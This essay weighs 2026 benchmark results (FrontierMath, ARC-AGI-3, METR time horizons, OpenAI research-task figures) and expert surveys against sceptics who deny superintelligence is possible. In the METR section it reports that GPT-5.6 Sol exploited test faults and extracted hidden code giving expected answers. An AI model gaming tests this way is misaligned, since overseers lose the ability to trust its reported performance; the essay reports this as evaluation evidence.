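Mathematics used to be a favourite example of what language models did badly, according to the August 2026 LessWrong post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*. One of the hardest tests of mathematical ability is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems by professional mathematicians. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, states that the problems have known answers but can each take an expert weeks. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private.

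GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in October 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. By then Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 and kept 41 of them private (systems-analysis.ru gives the count), so Astra's score amounts to 40 out of 41.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the older set, which is a good reason to be suspicious. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to (25%) and 11 of the 20 it didn't (55%). The difference could be chance, but if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, we'd expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI had access to.

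A newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives a very different figure. It consists of 68 conjectures by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 a problem, Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%.

Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom chose them, so a critic who cites the 3% as a sign of how far machines still have to go would have to compare it with a human score of zero. That comparison is unfair to people, though, since few mathematicians had worked hard on all 68, and none had a machine's speed.

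These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have already written. GPT-5.4 Pro had earlier solved an open problem from another Epoch collection, and Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed it, confirmed the solution (AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*). Three other models later solved it too. Solving an open problem is different from deciding which problems are worth posing, though, and Erdős was famous for both.

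### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns something new. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game by trial and error. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula, which applies to each level:

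score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1.

The human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 30 scores 11%. A model can therefore score low because it got stuck or because it used many more moves than the human.

Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. This harness keeps only the notes that the model writes for itself. Astra got 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared this 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like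 comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines "typical" as the median among players who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. This leaves out people who gave up, so if anything the comparison favors humans. Astra's run cost about $17,000, though, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

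This result counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail any test built from material that nobody can train for. The games Astra played were not public, but developers had known for months what such games were like and could have trained models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which improved much less on a separate private set of puzzle games. In one game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than its predecessor. The same doubt applies to Astra because it came out even later.

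The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

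Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks that take people ten minutes and 50% of those that take two hours. Its 50% time horizon is two hours, and the curve predicts about a 23% chance that it completes a task that takes a person eight hours. The agent may need only a few minutes for any of these tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The best models had begun to solve even the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to show where their ability ended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*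 warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

Cheating makes the figures even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on a new task set with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human completion times in the new set are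 estimates.

METR also tried tasks that a computer can't mark. It asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models had improved somewhat at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at this task, and it now rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it.

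The horizon is also much shorter outside software. METR (2026) found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer through its screen, as a person would. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes, so AI does not yet seem able to do the job of Marcus's cook.

### Real research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the work their staff hand to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

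By these figures, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks is a few hours rather than a working week. Part of the gap may come from the people used for comparison. METR's professionals start a task with little background, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions an estimate that an expert in the task's field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might then take an expert four.

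But Naam finds a larger gap when he requires success 80% of the time. He estimates that AI can then complete real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tools and impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's older chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He finds that the gap has been growing. This is strong evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office. It doesn't show that progress on real tasks has stopped, and OpenAI's success rates suggest that it hasn't.

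OpenAI's researchers still consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the company's figures. They attribute the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models mostly to people, although one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. One thought he still knew better than AI which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

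The best evidence for the disbelievers at the end of 2026 concerns judgement in choosing a question, assessing the quality of a piece of work, and designing something that experts will want to use. This is roughly where Dreyfus would have expected to find it. But he thought digital computers couldn't pick out what was essential at all, whereas present systems do it unevenly and are getting better. Critics who think these systems will stop improving before they match people have to explain why.

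### How the disbelievers have replied

Critics have mostly replied to these successes by saying that the tests measure the wrong thing. That reply is fair if it is consistent with what they said beforehand. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can fairly say the same now. Someone who said that no machine could solve such games, and then called them trivial when one did, ought to admit that the earlier claim was false. Floridi can avoid this problem by treating every new success as agency without intelligence, but only because his view no longer predicts that machines will fail.

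The word "AItheist" overstates what the best-known sceptics of recent years deny. LeCun and Marcus doubt current methods of building AI, but neither says that superintelligence is impossible. LeCun said in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He wants machines that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and he expects such machines to surpass us eventually. Marcus disputed that month that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. He has argued for years that building AGI requires combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

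After several Anthropic employees said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent machines. "We don't even know if they're possible," he wrote, and if they are, we are many technical innovations away from them.

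Newport claims less in his essay than in his title. A fairy tale is known to be false, but Newport says only that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. He does assert that current companies can't build it and that larger language models won't be enough. He dismisses the reply that AI itself might find the missing innovations as a "warmed-over version" of an idea from the 1960s, and links to Good's paper. An argument's age doesn't make it wrong, and in 1965 nobody could point to programs that did research tasks. Newport would have done better to say which innovations are missing and why machines can't help find them.

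An essay in the online magazine Persuasion comes closest to AItheism. Its author responds to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence by attacking the idea of superintelligence itself. He compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which we judge but can't calculate, and calls it "a fool's errand" to compare machines with people. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't make a program fit to practise law. He also argues that programs have been writing programs since the 1950s, when languages such as Fortran let people write short commands that a computer translated into many simpler ones. In his view, giving instructions to a chatbot is only the last stage of this. He thinks improvement can't continue without limit, because virtually all processes reach a point where they improve no further.

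The bar exam example is a good warning about tests, but it assumes that we can tell who is fit to practise law, and therefore that we can compare a machine with a lawyer. The history of programming languages is less convincing. Fortran translators never produced ideas for better translators, whereas OpenAI's agents write code for the next generation of agents and occasionally contribute an idea. His point about processes levelling off has the same gap as Floridi's S-curves, because it doesn't show that the limit is below human ability. He also hopes that AI will design a universal vaccine, which no human has managed, and that hope seems inconsistent with a belief in human superiority.

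### Motives

Some critics explain the belief in superintelligence by the interests of those who hold it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the people who warn most loudly about such machines are the ones building them. In O'Sullivan's account, talking about the end of the world makes them look indispensable, attracts enormous investment, and draws attention away from workers whose every movement an algorithm already tracks. Newport accepts that money plays a part, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks they sincerely believe in superintelligence.

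Believers can make a similar charge in return. Turing suspected in 1950 that people resist the idea of thinking machines because they like to believe that humans are superior, and that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking most. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to call superintelligence a fantasy, and so does a scholar who has spent a career arguing that it can't happen.

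All of these accusations could be true without making superintelligence any more or less possible. A motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something. Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up its research, but the report published in November 2026 was heavily redacted. Outsiders can't check the missing parts, so it's reasonable to ask what the company stands to gain. That isn't a reasonable ground for rejecting Good's argument, or Searle's, because readers can check every step themselves.

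There is also some evidence that the two sides really disagree about facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. On the risk of human extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether we could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a sample of experts, and they may have undisclosed motives, but evidence could at least reduce these disagreements.

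### How many experts say "never"

No major survey has asked AI researchers simply whether superintelligence is impossible. The nearest questions differ a good deal in wording, and so do the answers:

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | When machines will be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% said never |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | When there will be an even chance of a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 4.1% said never |
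| AI Impacts, 2023 | When "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Even chance by 2047; no published share for "never" |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will produce AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Whether most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Median chance of 80% |

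The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published the most useful figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which also reports the 2006 poll. They asked 170 people, including members of a conference on the philosophy of AI and some of the most cited AI researchers, in what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could also answer "never", which two people (1.2%) did for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50%, and 28 (16.5%) for 90%.

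Of the 28 who answered "never" for 90%, only the two who said the chance would never reach even 10% are close to thinking such a machine impossible. Someone who thinks the chance will rise to 85% and stay there has to give the same answer for 90%. Müller and Bostrom also asked what would happen once such a machine existed, and the median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of that.

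These figures may understate disbelief. Fewer than a third of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied, and those who found the question silly had little reason to reply. Müller and Bostrom also asked about most professions, not all intellectual activities. The question in the 2006 poll was much more demanding, since "every other aspect of human intelligence" might include consciousness, and ten times as many people answered "never".

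Wording strongly affects forecasts, even among people who expect such machines. In the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast reached an even chance in 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task, but in 2116 when it was about the full automation of every occupation. Yet a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts fitted each person's answers to a curve that eventually reaches 100%, so its combined forecast excludes the possibility that this never happens.

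The Forecasting Research Institute set a high standard for AGI, defining it as a system better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. The remaining 20% includes every later date, so it doesn't measure disbelief. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reported in November 2026 that several forecasters had since brought their dates forward, and he saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027.

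On these figures, few AI experts, probably a few per cent, believe that machines can never match people at most work. We know less about philosophers, or about how many people in any profession deny only that machines could surpass us at everything. Doubt about current methods was far more common, at least in 2025, when three quarters of the 475 people who answered the AAAI survey didn't expect larger versions of existing systems to become AGI. But a researcher who answered "very unlikely" could still have expected another method to succeed within ten years.
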